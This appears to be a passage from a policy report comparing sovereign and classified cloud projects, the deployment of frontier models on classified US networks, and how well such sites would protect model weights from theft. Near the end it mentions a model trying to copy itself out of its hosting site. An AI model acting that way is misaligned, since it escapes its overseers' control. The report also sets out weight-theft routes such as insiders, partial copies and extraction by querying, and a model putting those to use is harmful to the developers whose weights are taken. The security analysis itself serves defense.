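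AWS is more confident about its own hardware. It says its employees have no technical means of reaching customers' data on its main computing service, and that an outside security firm has reviewed the design. It also says that since it began reporting such disclosures in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the US. That is a good record, but Strubel was concerned about choices that last 20 or 30 years, and alliances may change in that time.

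A certificate from SecNumCloud, the French scheme for sovereign clouds, is weak evidence that a cloud would keep out a determined spy service. According to ANSSI's 2024 guidance, *Recommandations pour l'hébergement dans le cloud des systèmes d'information sensibles*, the certificate is meant to protect against cybercriminals and foreign laws. ANSSI puts persistent, targeted attacks by states in a separate category, the "strategic threat". For systems vital to the nation, which such attackers target systematically, it prefers clouds with physically dedicated machines, so that an intruder can't cross over from another customer.

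An air gap alone doesn't make a cloud sovereign. In July 2026 Microsoft and the French AI developer Mistral announced a "sovereign" AI offer that customers could run disconnected from outside networks. *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* (Belfiore, 2026) reported that the offer did not meet the French definition of sovereignty, presumably because it still depended too much on an American company.

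### Who owns them, who runs them and how long they took

The table compares five projects. The last column covers the period from the first public date to the start of service, except for S3NS, where it covers the period from the government policy behind the project to the certificate.

| Cloud | Owner or builder | Operator | Main approval | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German companies | AWS staff living in the EU | AWS's own framework, with an outside audit | 27 months (October 2023 to January 2026) |
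| S3NS (France) | Thales, using Google technology | S3NS | SecNumCloud | 53 months at most (July 2021 to December 2025) |
| Bleu (France) | Orange and Capgemini, using Microsoft technology | Bleu | SecNumCloud, expected by the end of 2026 | 65 months (May 2021 to October 2026) |
| Australia's Top Secret cloud | AWS | AWS | Australian approval for Top Secret data | 30 to 41 months planned (July 2024 to 2027) |
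| Google's air-gapped cloud for NATO | Google supplies it | Depends on the contract | NATO approval | Unknown (contract announced November 2025) |

### The AWS European Sovereign Cloud

AWS announced its plan for a European Sovereign Cloud in October 2023, according to Windows Report's *Amazon Launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud to Address User Concerns*. The first region opened in Brandenburg, Germany, on January 15, 2026, with more than 90 services. That was about two weeks after the target date given in TelecomTV's *AWS activates sovereign cloud in Europe*.

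The AWS European Sovereign Cloud is physically and logically separate from the rest of AWS, and only EU residents operate it, according to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026). AWS is gradually moving to a staff of only EU citizens. In exceptional cases, authorized employees in Europe can use their own copy of the source code to maintain the services. AWS says the cloud could run indefinitely if Europe lost contact with the rest of the world.

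This protects fairly well against foreign operators and loss of service, but less well against foreign law, because the German companies that own and run the cloud still belong to Amazon. Germany's cybersecurity agency contributed to the design and said it would monitor how AWS implements the security and sovereignty features, but AWS wrote the sovereignty framework that its auditors check it against.

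### S3NS, Bleu and the French certificate

France's rules are stricter about ownership. Version 3.2 of ANSSI's SecNumCloud rulebook, *Prestataires de services d'informatique en nuage (SecNumCloud)* (2022), added requirements on how a provider is set up and who its shareholders are, according to *SecNumCloud, one of Europe's most demanding security standards*, a guide by LSTI, a firm that evaluates providers. Forrester's *S3NS Summit Highlights Sovereignty And Trusted Cloud Progress* reports that a single non-EU company can hold at most 24 percent of the capital or votes, and all non-EU companies together at most 39 percent. Amazon's European cloud could not qualify under those limits.

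The rules allow foreign technology if a European company runs it. S3NS, a subsidiary of the French defense company Thales, runs Google's cloud software under this arrangement. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a member of the French parliament complained that Thales and Google were already advertising the service, although it would not be ready before the second half of 2024. ANSSI qualified it on December 17, 2025. ANSSI's *Décision de qualification d'un service* (2025) is valid for three years and attests that the service offers protection against non-European law.

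Bleu, owned equally by Orange and the consulting firm Capgemini, does the same with licensed Microsoft technology, according to the European Commission's merger decision. Mobile Europe's *Capgemini and Orange's trusted cloud j-v Bleu begins commercial operations* dates the first announcement to May 2021. In January 2024, Orange planned to start the first services at the end of that year and obtain the certificate in 2025 (Orange, 2024). The expected certification date later moved to the first half of 2026, according to ActuIA's *Orange Business obtains SecNumCloud security visa for its Cloud Avenue SecNum offering*, and then to the end of 2026, according to Thinkproject, a software company that works with Bleu.

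*Le cloud Bleu est là* (Clapaud, 2026) reports that Bleu had opened for general use by October 2026, with several dozen services and about a hundred expected by the end of the year. An order requiring the SecNumCloud standard for the state's sensitive data took effect in August 2026, according to *Le géant français OVHcloud décroche la prestigieuse qualification SecNumCloud* (Boero, 2026). Bleu presumably can't sell hosting for that data until it qualifies.

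Both ventures started with working software, as AWS did with the CIA, yet they took far longer than the CIA's 19 months. One likely reason is that a new company had to learn to run another company's cloud. Another is the certificate, which involves 1,200 checks. The telecom company Free Pro needed more than two years to get one for its private cloud, according to *Grande nouvelle pour Free Pro, qui décroche enfin le graal* (Boero, 2026). At Strubel's hearing, however, the inquiry's rapporteur mentioned six months for qualifying a new service. The two periods may be counted from different starting points, as with American authorizations.

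Germany's cybersecurity agency prefers to rate clouds on a scale with several levels of control, and the European Commission has adopted a similar scale. Strubel thinks scores are useful for measuring dependence but not for deciding whether foreign law applies, because a provider is either subject to it or not. A cloud could score well overall and still be fully subject to foreign law.

### Australia's Top Secret cloud

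Australia has put secrecy ahead of independence from American companies. In July 2024 its government announced that AWS would set up a Top Secret cloud with the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, for at least A$2 billion over ten years. Albanese and Marles called the cloud sovereign in *Australian Government partners with Amazon Web Services to bolster national defence*. AWS will build and run it, according to iTnews' *Australian government signs AWS to deliver $2bn top-secret cloud*. Ten intelligence agencies will use it to share material, according to the Office of National Intelligence's *Australian Government Announces Top Secret Cloud*.

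An American company will operate the cloud that holds Australia's most sensitive intelligence. Some experts have challenged the government's claim that the cloud is "fully sovereign" (Brookes, *Australia's Top Secret cloud and the battle for sovereignty*). Australia already shares much of its intelligence with the United States, so it may see exposure to American law as a tolerable risk.

The Australian timetable is useful evidence of how long Top Secret regions take to build. The project is due to take two and a half to three and a half years from announcement to launch, even though AWS had already built at least two such regions for the United States and could reuse the design. The timetable also seems to start near the beginning of the work, unlike most of the American dates. It is only a plan, and Brookes reported doubts about whether AWS could meet it and whether Australia has enough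 people with security clearances to build and run the cloud.

### Google's air-gapped cloud

Google sells a version of its cloud that customers can install on their own premises and run without a connection to the internet or to Google. In November 2025 it announced a contract to supply this system to NATO's Communications and Information Agency, for the alliance's analysis and training center in Poland.

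This design is the closest in the table to an ordinary classified computer room. The customer controls the building, and Google can't switch the system off remotely. The customer still needs Google for new software and spare parts, so the system protects better against a sudden cutoff than against a long one. It could also be quicker to set up than a whole cloud region, because it needs only a secure room with enough power, but too few dates are public to say how much quicker.

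### NATO Restricted

In September 2026 AWS became the first cloud provider approved to handle NATO Restricted information in every member state. *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the approval process. AWS documented how it complied with D32, NATO's directive on handling such information in the public cloud. Spain's National Cryptologic Center then assessed the services, and NATO approved the center's findings and shared them with the other allies.

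Spain also cleared the AWS region in Aragón for its own equivalent marking, Difusión Limitada, which required a security evaluation of the data centers. AWS already held Spain's general security certificate at the highest level, and the center had approved 28 AWS security services and features.

NATO Restricted is the lowest of the alliance's four classification levels, below NATO Confidential, NATO Secret and Cosmic Top Secret. The United States has no matching level. AWS's NATO Restricted approval covers ordinary AWS regions with internet connections, so it is a much smaller step than the American approvals for Secret and Top Secret data. An AWS executive still described it as the result of a "multi-year effort" (Kelly, 2026, *AWS becomes first hyperscaler to secure 'NATO Restricted' approval*).

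NATO's approval of AWS has little to do with sovereignty. It covers 15 AWS regions, only seven of them in mainland Europe. The others are presumably in Britain and North America. In *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America*, Tucker (2026) took the approval as a sign of Europe's dependence on the United States.

Spain's role is a promising example of reciprocity, since one country's assessment now serves the whole alliance. AWS expects this to save its customers time and money. But each customer still has to get its own system accredited, and each government runs its own process, so the saving could be modest.

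### What a sovereign cloud would add for model weights

The benefit depends partly on where the developer is. A European developer that keeps its weights with an American provider runs some risk that an American agency will demand them or cut off the service. Moving to a cloud like S3NS would reduce both risks. An American developer working with its own government would not benefit from protection from American law, and using such a cloud would give a European government legal power over the company that held the weights.

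Either developer would have to trust the operator. Strubel told the Assemblée nationale that SecNumCloud does not protect data from the cloud operator. The scheme relies on the operator to protect the data from everyone else, so it requires a European operator. An American developer would therefore be giving a foreign company's administrators a way to access its most valuable files.

The developer might also find it hard to get a copy back. S3NS's customers value that Google can't interrupt the service, and AWS similarly promises its European customers that their service would survive being cut off from the outside world. If an American developer found that a model was dangerous and wanted to withdraw every copy, it could not count on switching off one in a cloud built to resist outside shutdown. A contract could require the operator to delete the weights, but the developer would have trouble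 checking that it had. An emergency withdrawal would then need the cooperation of a second government.

Updates are another difficulty. A large cloud receives software updates every day, and Strubel warned that security declines quickly without them. He also pointed out that engineers can't correct an AI model with a simple patch and have to retrain it. A sovereign host would therefore need new weights for each correction, and every delivery would be another chance to steal them.

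These clouds are also probably too small for frontier training. Amazon plans to invest €7.8 billion in the German cloud by 2040, according to TelecomTV. At $1.15 to the euro and the $38 million per megawatt used earlier for Amazon's American expansion, that would buy about 235 megawatts if Amazon spent it all on AI equipment. The training example in the section on buildings needs 300 megawatts. Much of the money will presumably go on ordinary servers, and it has to last about 15 years. Australia's A$2 billion would buy about 34 megawatts on the same basis, at 65 US cents to the Australian dollar. Either sum could easily pay for running a finished model for several agencies, which takes a megawatt or two.

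### Does local control make a cloud safer?

The best evidence that it can comes from S3NS. Its French engineers have access to Google's source code and can inspect and test each update before installing it. Strubel remarked that Google's updates get much closer scrutiny there than Microsoft's do on ordinary French government computers, where they install almost automatically. A reviewer won't find every flaw, but it helps to have a second organization looking for tampering, and few customers of a normal cloud have one.

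Local suppliers can also make a country less vulnerable to a single failure. Shortly before the 2024 Paris Olympics, a faulty update to the leading security product disabled millions of computers around the world. Strubel said France suffered relatively less, partly because it relied less on that product.

However, a new operator brings its own administrators, subcontractors and buildings, any of which a spy service could target. ANSSI warns that attackers target clouds because they concentrate so much data. Strubel said the attacks his agency handles increasingly start with a supplier, such as a maintenance firm or a cloud provider. AWS plans to extend its European cloud to sites in Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, with local staff at each.

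Local control could well be worth these risks for a ministry's own records. The ministry can delete the old copy of its data after moving to a new provider, so the data is safer if the new provider is more careful. But a developer that supplied its model to several sovereign clouds would be adding to the copies it already keeps, and a thief would need to steal only one.

Suppose a developer's own site has a 1 percent chance of having the weights stolen in a given year, and nine countries each host a copy at an equally secure site. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft rises to 9.6 percent. If closer local scrutiny halved the risk at all ten sites, the chance would still be 4.9 percent. To bring it back to 1 percent, scrutiny would have to cut the risk at each site to about a tenth. The sites would probably share some software flaws, so the risks would be less independent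 and the total somewhat lower.

Governments may want their own copies of models anyway, because a country can spend five years building a sovereign cloud and still depend on a foreign developer for the model it most wants to run there. Strubel said in April 2026 that ANSSI had no access to Anthropic's Mythos and had to judge it from other people's accounts.

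## Frontier models already placed in classified environments

Companies have been installing copies of their AI models on classified American networks since 2024. The intelligence agencies, the military and the nuclear weapons laboratories have their own networks and approve systems separately, so Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI can each claim a first. The copies are for inference, which means running a finished model to get answers.

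### GPT-4 for the intelligence agencies

In May 2024 Microsoft put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on a cloud with no internet connection, so that US intelligence agencies could use it on Top Secret information. The work took 18 months and included overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa, according to *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies* (Manson, 2024). A Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet.

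Microsoft had been running a Top Secret region for more than a year when this work began, so it probably spent little of the 18 months looking for a site or a customer. It seems to have spent more of the time working out what to do. William Chappell, the Microsoft technology chief responsible for the project, said his team wasn't sure at the start how to go about it. OpenAI also didn't release GPT-4 publicly until March 2023, about four months into the project. A company doing the same job today could learn from Microsoft's experience and should need less time.

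However, the 18 months don't include approval. The service went live on May 2, 2024, and Chappell said five days later that it was answering questions, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. About 10,000 people could in theory use it.

Chappell called the model "static" because it could read files but not learn from them. Most deployed models are also static, in that their weights don't change with use. This matters more on a classified network, because a model that learned from one analyst's questions might reveal them to another analyst who wasn't cleared to see them. But a static model also goes out of date, and GPT-4 had already been public for more than 13 months when the intelligence agencies' copy went live.

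### Claude on the military's networks

Anthropic's Claude reached the military's classified networks in late 2024. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic was the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work. Palantir, a defense software company, hosted Claude inside secure military networks, and Amazon supplied the cloud. Anthropic could therefore rely on a platform that officials had already approved, and Claude probably inherited many of that platform's security controls. Without a start date for the work, we can't compare how long it took with Microsoft's timeline.

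Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, described the military's Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent. It sat on top of existing software, appeared only in certain places and had no connection to weapons. The military still came to depend on it. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reported that Claude was the only model available in the military's classified systems in February 2026. A senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive.

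Once a model is on a classified network, its developer sees only what the government lets the developer's cleared staff see, so Anthropic may not have known much about how the military used its model. One of Axios' sources doubted that the company could see enough of the Pentagon's operations to be comfortable with every use, while another said it could see them and was confident that the military was following its policies. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) notes that when Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in a deadly airstrike on the first day of the Iran war, he said he didn't know.

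### o3 at Los Alamos

On January 30, 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced an agreement to install OpenAI's latest reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. The laboratory would first move Venado to a classified network, where researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it.

Moving a supercomputer to a classified network mostly means changing what it connects to and who may use it. Staff disconnect it from the open network, connect it to the classified one and get the new setup authorized. Only cleared people can then log in, and they must follow the rules for classified material when they take results off the machine.

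Mark Chadwick, an associate laboratory director at Los Alamos National Laboratory, said the plan for Venado had "always been to move it to the secure network" and that the pace of AI had made the move happen quickly (*Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science*, Los Alamos National Laboratory, May 2025).

Los Alamos National Laboratory announced on August 28, 2025, just under seven months after the agreement, that Venado was running o3. OpenAI had released o3 to the public that April. The weapons laboratories therefore got the model at most four and a half months after the public did, whereas the intelligence agencies had waited more than 13 months for GPT-4.

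Keating reported in Vox that the weights arrived in locked briefcases in May 2025, but Los Alamos did not mention the delivery in its own announcements. If Keating's date is right, three to four months passed between the delivery and the announcement, though the model may have been in use for some of that time. Carrying the weights to New Mexico would have taken about a day, so installation, testing and approval presumably took most of the rest.

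In Venado's first year, researchers used it to study materials, disease treatment and the energy grid, among other things. After the move it was reserved for national security science, which left other researchers without it. Los Alamos planned another AI machine for basic science in 2026. The lab had got AI chips onto a classified network quickly by taking them from unclassified work, a sensible approach that works only if a machine can be spared.

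### The order to remove Claude

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use the model for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On March 5 the Pentagon formally notified Anthropic that it had labeled the company a supply-chain risk, which bars the department and its contractors from using Anthropic's products. President Trump gave the military six months to phase Claude out (Fortune, 2026).

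Replacing the model itself takes minutes, according to Scientific American. A source close to Palantir told the magazine that it was "simple to swap out the models and to install new ones". The surrounding software sends text to a model and gets text back, so engineers can connect it to a different model without rebuilding everything else.

The new model still has to pass its own security reviews before it can be used on a classified system, and staff have to disconnect the old one from each tool separately. Kahn called software changes at the Pentagon "excruciating" and said even installing Microsoft Office takes many months.

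The tools then have to work with a model they weren't designed for. Suppose an intelligence unit has a program that uses Claude to extract names and places from field reports and enter them in a database. A replacement model might spell foreign names differently or leave out ambiguous ones. The program would keep running, but errors would gradually build up in the database. To avoid this, someone has to run old reports through both models, compare the results and rewrite the instructions for each such program.

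People also have to adjust when a model is replaced. Experienced users learn which requests a model handles badly and which answers they need to check. Kahn worried that they would keep looking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones. Users with the most elaborate workarounds for Claude would have the most to relearn.

On March 17 Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military would need more than a month just to start moving off the Anthropic products it was using in its Iran operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 percent of the work had moved to other models. He said everything on Maven, Palantir's system for handling battlefield intelligence,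 had moved "months ago", and he expected to finish by the end of September.

The six-month deadline, counted from the formal notice, was September 5, and the Pentagon missed it by at least a few weeks. It had an order from the president, and OpenAI had already agreed to supply a replacement when the six months began. A federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), so the Pentagon had no legal reason to stop and has probably finished by now.

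Some of the delay may have come from people who didn't want to change. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters they thought Claude was better than the alternatives and were reluctant to give it up (KSL, *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*). Michael said in September that Maven users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. He had led the negotiations with Anthropic, which gave him a strong motive to say this, but both accounts could be true because OpenAI had released new models in between.

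The ban also seems to have had at least one exception. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos.

### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to deploy AI from eight companies on its IL6 and IL7 networks. The companies were SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, the developer of Grok. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle were already selling the Pentagon classified computing, and Michael described Microsoft and AWS as infrastructure companies. These three may therefore host models more than supply them.

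Michael also said that some of the models would be open source. Anyone can download an open model's weights, so hiding them gains nothing. Running such a model on a classified network protects the analysts' questions and the documents they feed in. These deployments therefore provide little evidence about whether classified regions could guard a secret model.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the War Department, gave no dates for service. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether all eight had full authorization or some were still on an expedited path to it. In its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), Senator Warren's office complained that the department had not released meaningful information about the contractual limits on the tools or told Congress and the public how it was using them.

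OpenAI's agreement is the best documented. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes. Biddle obtained more than 400 pages of the paperwork through a lawsuit and found that these prototypes became the basis of the AI tools on the department's classified networks. OpenAI at first stayed out of classified deployment because it didn't think its safeguards were ready, but it agreed to go ahead on February 27, 2026.

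OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI runs its models only in the cloud and won't install them on edge devices, meaning equipment in the field such as drones. It runs its own safety software around the model, including classifiers, programs that check for forbidden uses. It also provides engineers and safety researchers who hold security clearances. A contract amendment that Biddle obtained allows the engineers to work at combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations.

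On paper, these terms give OpenAI more control than it would have if it only delivered the model weights. They also create more work after delivery, as close supervision would for any developer. Someone has to bring each classifier update into the classified network, and each engineer needs a clearance.

According to Michael's remarks, both ChatGPT and Grok were running on Maven by September 10. Both were very likely still running there in December. Google had signed a deal for classified work by the end of April, a source told Reuters, but the deal doesn't establish that its Gemini model was in service. The same uncertainty applies to whatever Nvidia and Reflection are supplying.

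OpenAI therefore took at most about six and a half months to go from agreement to use, and probably less, because the Maven work had moved to new models months before Michael spoke. Measured from the July 2025 prototype contract, the upper limit is about 14 months.

### From 18 months to under three

Reuters reported on May 1 that "newer AI entrants" said the military had cut the time to bring them onto Secret and Top Secret networks to less than three months. The process had previously taken 18 months or longer.

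Reuters attributes the figure to unnamed companies, not to the Pentagon. These companies had recently entered the market or were trying to, and they stood to benefit if customers and investors thought the Pentagon was buying quickly. Reuters also doesn't specify at what point the three months start or end, a common problem with approval times.

The dates are another reason for caution. The companies were describing what had happened since the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, about nine weeks before May 1. Few companies could have started from nothing and finished in that time, so the figure probably includes some that had started earlier and some that were repeating what officials had told them to expect.

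A large improvement is still plausible. The Pentagon badly needed replacements for Claude, and senior officials wanted them approved. The classified regions already existed, so a new model could inherit much of its security from them. Officials who have already approved one large language model also know what to ask about the next, and Kahn told DefenseScoop that Anthropic had "paved the way" by being first.

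The older figure isn't a very good baseline either. It matches the 18 months Microsoft spent on GPT-4, but Microsoft was building the system during those months, and the approval came afterwards. If the two figures cover different stages, the improvement is less than sixfold.

The Pentagon's rollout of ChatGPT on an unclassified system doesn't suggest that three months is now normal. GenAI.mil, the department's main AI platform, handles sensitive information only up to IL5, which is below Secret. On June 16, 2026, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be available there in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). It arrived on August 31, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

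ChatGPT may well have reached classified users on Maven before it reached unclassified users on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon needed to replace Claude on Maven at once, while GenAI.mil already had other models, and more than 1.3 million people had used it by May. How long approval takes may depend more on how urgently the Pentagon wants a model and how many people will have access to it than on whether the data is secret.

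A model can also be available on a network but work poorly there. An official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude on a home computer could accomplish what took four hours on government systems. The official couldn't connect other programs to the GenAI.mil models, build agents or use the models inside email. A classified network is likely to be at least as restrictive. A developer that measured only the time until its model answered a first question would miss most of these limits.

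### Claude in customers' own data centers

On December 2, 2026, AWS and Anthropic began offering Claude for installation in customers' own data centers. The service uses AWS AI Factories, which AWS announced a year earlier for governments and regulated industries. The customer provides the building, power and network connections, and AWS installs and runs the equipment, much as it would a private region (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*). AWS says this arrangement saves years.

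Customers can choose among several Anthropic models, including Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. Fable is available only in some regions. Customers' questions and the model's calculations stay within their secure perimeter, and AWS says its hardware prevents its operators from seeing the data. Anthropic can't see the data either, and neither company can use it for training.

Wheatley describes the offering as a service for regulated companies, and the Turkish bank Akbank is an early customer. It isn't a classified service, but the arrangement would suit a classified site because it closely resembles the cloud that AWS installed for the CIA in 2014. A classified version would still need the usual accreditation, authorization and cleared staff.

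The Pentagon is the most obvious American customer, but the department and its contractors can't use Claude, wherever it is hosted, while the supply-chain label stands. An allied government, or an intelligence agency outside the Pentagon, might be interested if its own rules allowed it.

AWS's promises about access mainly concern the customer's data. A bank wants to be sure that AWS can't read its records, but Anthropic also has to be sure that no one who works at the bank or breaks into it can copy Claude.

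### Copies for use

None of these projects involved training a frontier model from scratch, and none put a developer's only copy of a model in a classified environment. OpenAI continued to offer GPT-4 and o3 to the public. When the Pentagon removed Claude, Anthropic continued to sell it to other customers.

Specialized versions could be a partial exception. If an agency adapted a model using classified documents, it would have to keep the new weights on a classified network, because a model can sometimes repeat what it learned in training. The agency might then hold the only copy of that version. The developer would still have the original model, so a thief who wanted its general abilities wouldn't need the agency's version.

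The projects are still good evidence that a government can get a finished model running on a classified network in several months if the machine, network and users are ready.

The times in the table cover different stages. Microsoft's covers engineering before accreditation. The times for o3, ChatGPT and Grok are upper limits, because each model may have been in use before its use was announced.

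| Model | Where it runs or ran | Start | In use | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Isolated Microsoft cloud for intelligence agencies | Work began about November 2022 | Live May 2, 2024, before accreditation | 18 months |
| Claude | Military classified networks, through Palantir and Amazon | Unknown | Approved late 2024; about 90% replaced by September 10, 2026 | Unknown |
| o3 | Venado supercomputer, Los Alamos | Agreement January 30, 2025 | By August 28, 2025 | 7 months at most |
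| ChatGPT | Maven | Classified agreement February 27, 2026 | By September 10, 2026 | 6.5 months at most |
| Grok | Maven | Agreement announced May 1, 2026 | By September 10, 2026 | 4.5 months at most from the announcement |
| Models from the other companies in the May agreements | IL6 and IL7 networks | Agreements announced May 1, 2026 | No date announced with the agreements | Unknown |

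## Whether these regions would protect model weights from theft

Companies can get a model running in a classified region, but that doesn't show that the region would keep a foreign spy service from taking the weights. The usual case for trusting the regions is short:

1. Classified regions keep the government's secrets from capable foreign states.
2. Model weights are data, just as those secrets are.
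3. So classified regions would keep model weights from capable foreign states.

For classified and sovereign clouds to be a good precedent for protecting model weights, they must have a very good record of keeping secrets, and the measures that protect documents must also protect weights. Their record is good but not as good as it looks, and weights differ from documents in ways that matter for theft.

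### What government systems have lost

Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, copied many classified documents and gave them to journalists in 2013. He had a clearance and an administrator's access, so walls, guards and isolated networks did little to stop him. Afterward the NSA began requiring two authorized people to sign off on high-risk tasks, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). The agency also monitored staff for unusual behavior and ran independent security audits.

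In 2016 someone copied the CIA's hacking tools from an internal system, and in March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had them. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) called the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history.

TechTarget reported that the system didn't monitor its users, so the CIA learned of the theft only from WikiLeaks, a year later. Users shared administrator passwords, and the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. According to the Daily Dot, investigators said the CIA had "moved too slowly" to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches at other agencies.

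The report became evidence in the trial of Joshua Schulte, a former CIA employee. His lawyers argued that security was so poor that hundreds of people might have had access to the same files, according to ITPro's *CIA Vault 7 leak blamed on "woefully lax" attitude to cyber security*. A jury convicted him in 2022.

The CIA's system presumably had an accredited building, an authorization and cleared users, but it lacked the controls that would have caught the theft. It seems to have been the CIA's own, not part of the AWS Top Secret region, which may well be better monitored. Still, an agency that rents space in a region decides who can copy its files, so it could repeat many of the same mistakes.

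Neither Snowden nor Schulte is known to have taken the files on a foreign state's orders. Their cases show what one insider can do without a spy service's help, and a spy service can also recruit insiders. RAND asked experts to score how likely different attackers were to succeed with each method. For bribery by the most capable states, the score corresponded to a chance of more than 80 percent. The experts were scoring attacks on an average technology company with basic security, so the chance at a classified site should be lower, though they didn't estimate by how much.

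In 2008, malware called agent.btz spread through the Defense Department's systems, including classified ones. RAND traces it to a USB device found in a parking lot at a base in the Middle East. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks that test their own isolation detect unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. Most of these events are probably harmless accidents, but a patient attacker could exploit one.

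Defenders of the regions can reply that a handful of famous losses in a decade or two is a small share of what a thief could have taken, since millions of people hold American security clearances and the agencies have enormous archives. The regions are also very likely more secure than almost any commercial network.

Known thefts from classified systems are an undercount. The NSA and CIA losses became famous because the material appeared in public. The CIA's investigators admitted that if a hostile state had taken the tools and kept quiet, the agency might still not have known. They thought the same was true of most data on the agency's mission systems. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-priority state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that stole a model's weights would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

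### How weights differ from documents

A loss rate that an intelligence agency could tolerate for documents might be far too high for model weights. An agency's secrets are spread over millions of files in separate compartments, so a thief with access to one compartment gets only some of them. A model's value is concentrated in a single set of files, which is why the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats data centers for frontier training as a distinct class of infrastructure.

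The size of model weights is only a modest obstacle to theft. The CIA estimated that the thief in its case took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes (quoted in World Socialist Web Site, 2020), a range that includes a one-terabyte model. AI Frontiers notes that copying files of this size is trivial for someone whose access has no speed limit.

A thief may not need the whole terabyte. RAND points out that models still perform decently when each weight is rounded to four bits, which would halve the size of a model stored at one byte per weight. Many models are also divided into "experts", parts that are used selectively, and RAND warns that stealing perhaps a quarter of such a model might be enough to gain dangerous capabilities.

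Encryption also protects weights less well than it protects documents. A document can stay encrypted on disk until someone opens it, but in today's systems a model's weights have to be unencrypted inside the accelerators for as long as the model is answering questions. If the service runs all day, encrypting the disks mainly helps against disk theft. An intruder who controls the server may be able to read the weights from memory.

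Developers also run a lot of code near the weights. Researchers adapt the model, test it and study its internal workings, and RAND notes that popular tools for this work give full access to the weights. These tools rely on many outside software packages, any of which could contain code planted by an attacker. RAND doubts that popular machine-learning platforms would pass a strict security review.

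RAND's experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a number in the low tens, while others thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary or impractical.

Every answer also reveals a little about the model that produced it. A rival can train another model to imitate the answers, and researchers have recovered small parts of OpenAI models' weights by querying them as ordinary customers. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, told AI Frontiers that cryptographers have decades of evidence that a key can be used 100 million times without exposing it. Nobody has comparable evidence for AI models. This leakage is a bigger concern for a model sold to the public than for one that only cleared analysts can use.

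Weights are easier to protect than documents in one respect, because nobody has to read them. An analyst has to see a secret report to use it, and can then remember it or photograph the screen. Nobody can memorize a terabyte of numbers, and Nevo says most work at AI companies doesn't require direct access to a frontier model's full weights. A secure site could therefore release the model's answers while making anything as large as the model very slow to copy.

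Ordinary cloud regions are designed to let customers move data out easily. In its JWCC contract, the Pentagon asked each provider how it would move up to 100 exabytes out of its cloud, because customers don't want to be trapped with one supplier. A region able to do this could send out a one-terabyte model very quickly unless someone limited outbound transfers.

Such a limit would not protect the ideas behind a model. According to a separate RAND report, algorithmic insights are scattered through code, documents, messages and people's memories, and can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. These insights are much more like traditional government secrets than weights are, so a classified region would probably protect them about as well as it protects other secrets.

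### What the draft SL5 standard adds

The draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues is a detailed attempt to work out what protection model weights need beyond ordinary classified security. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years to spend on the operation, and a budget of up to $1 billion. It can also use infrastructure and access that its government has built up over decades.

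The draft is meant to prevent both theft and sabotage, and to protect research code and the model's inputs and outputs as well as its weights. It also considers a model that tries to copy itself out of the site. Many of the same defenses would help against that, but version 0.1 has no measures specifically for it.

This version of the standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers only measures that take a long time to prepare. The complete standard will add to IL6, the Pentagon's level for Secret data. Thiergart and colleagues consulted security staff from frontier AI companies and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. Their choice of IL6 as a base suggests that a Secret region is a good place to start but isn't sufficient on its own.

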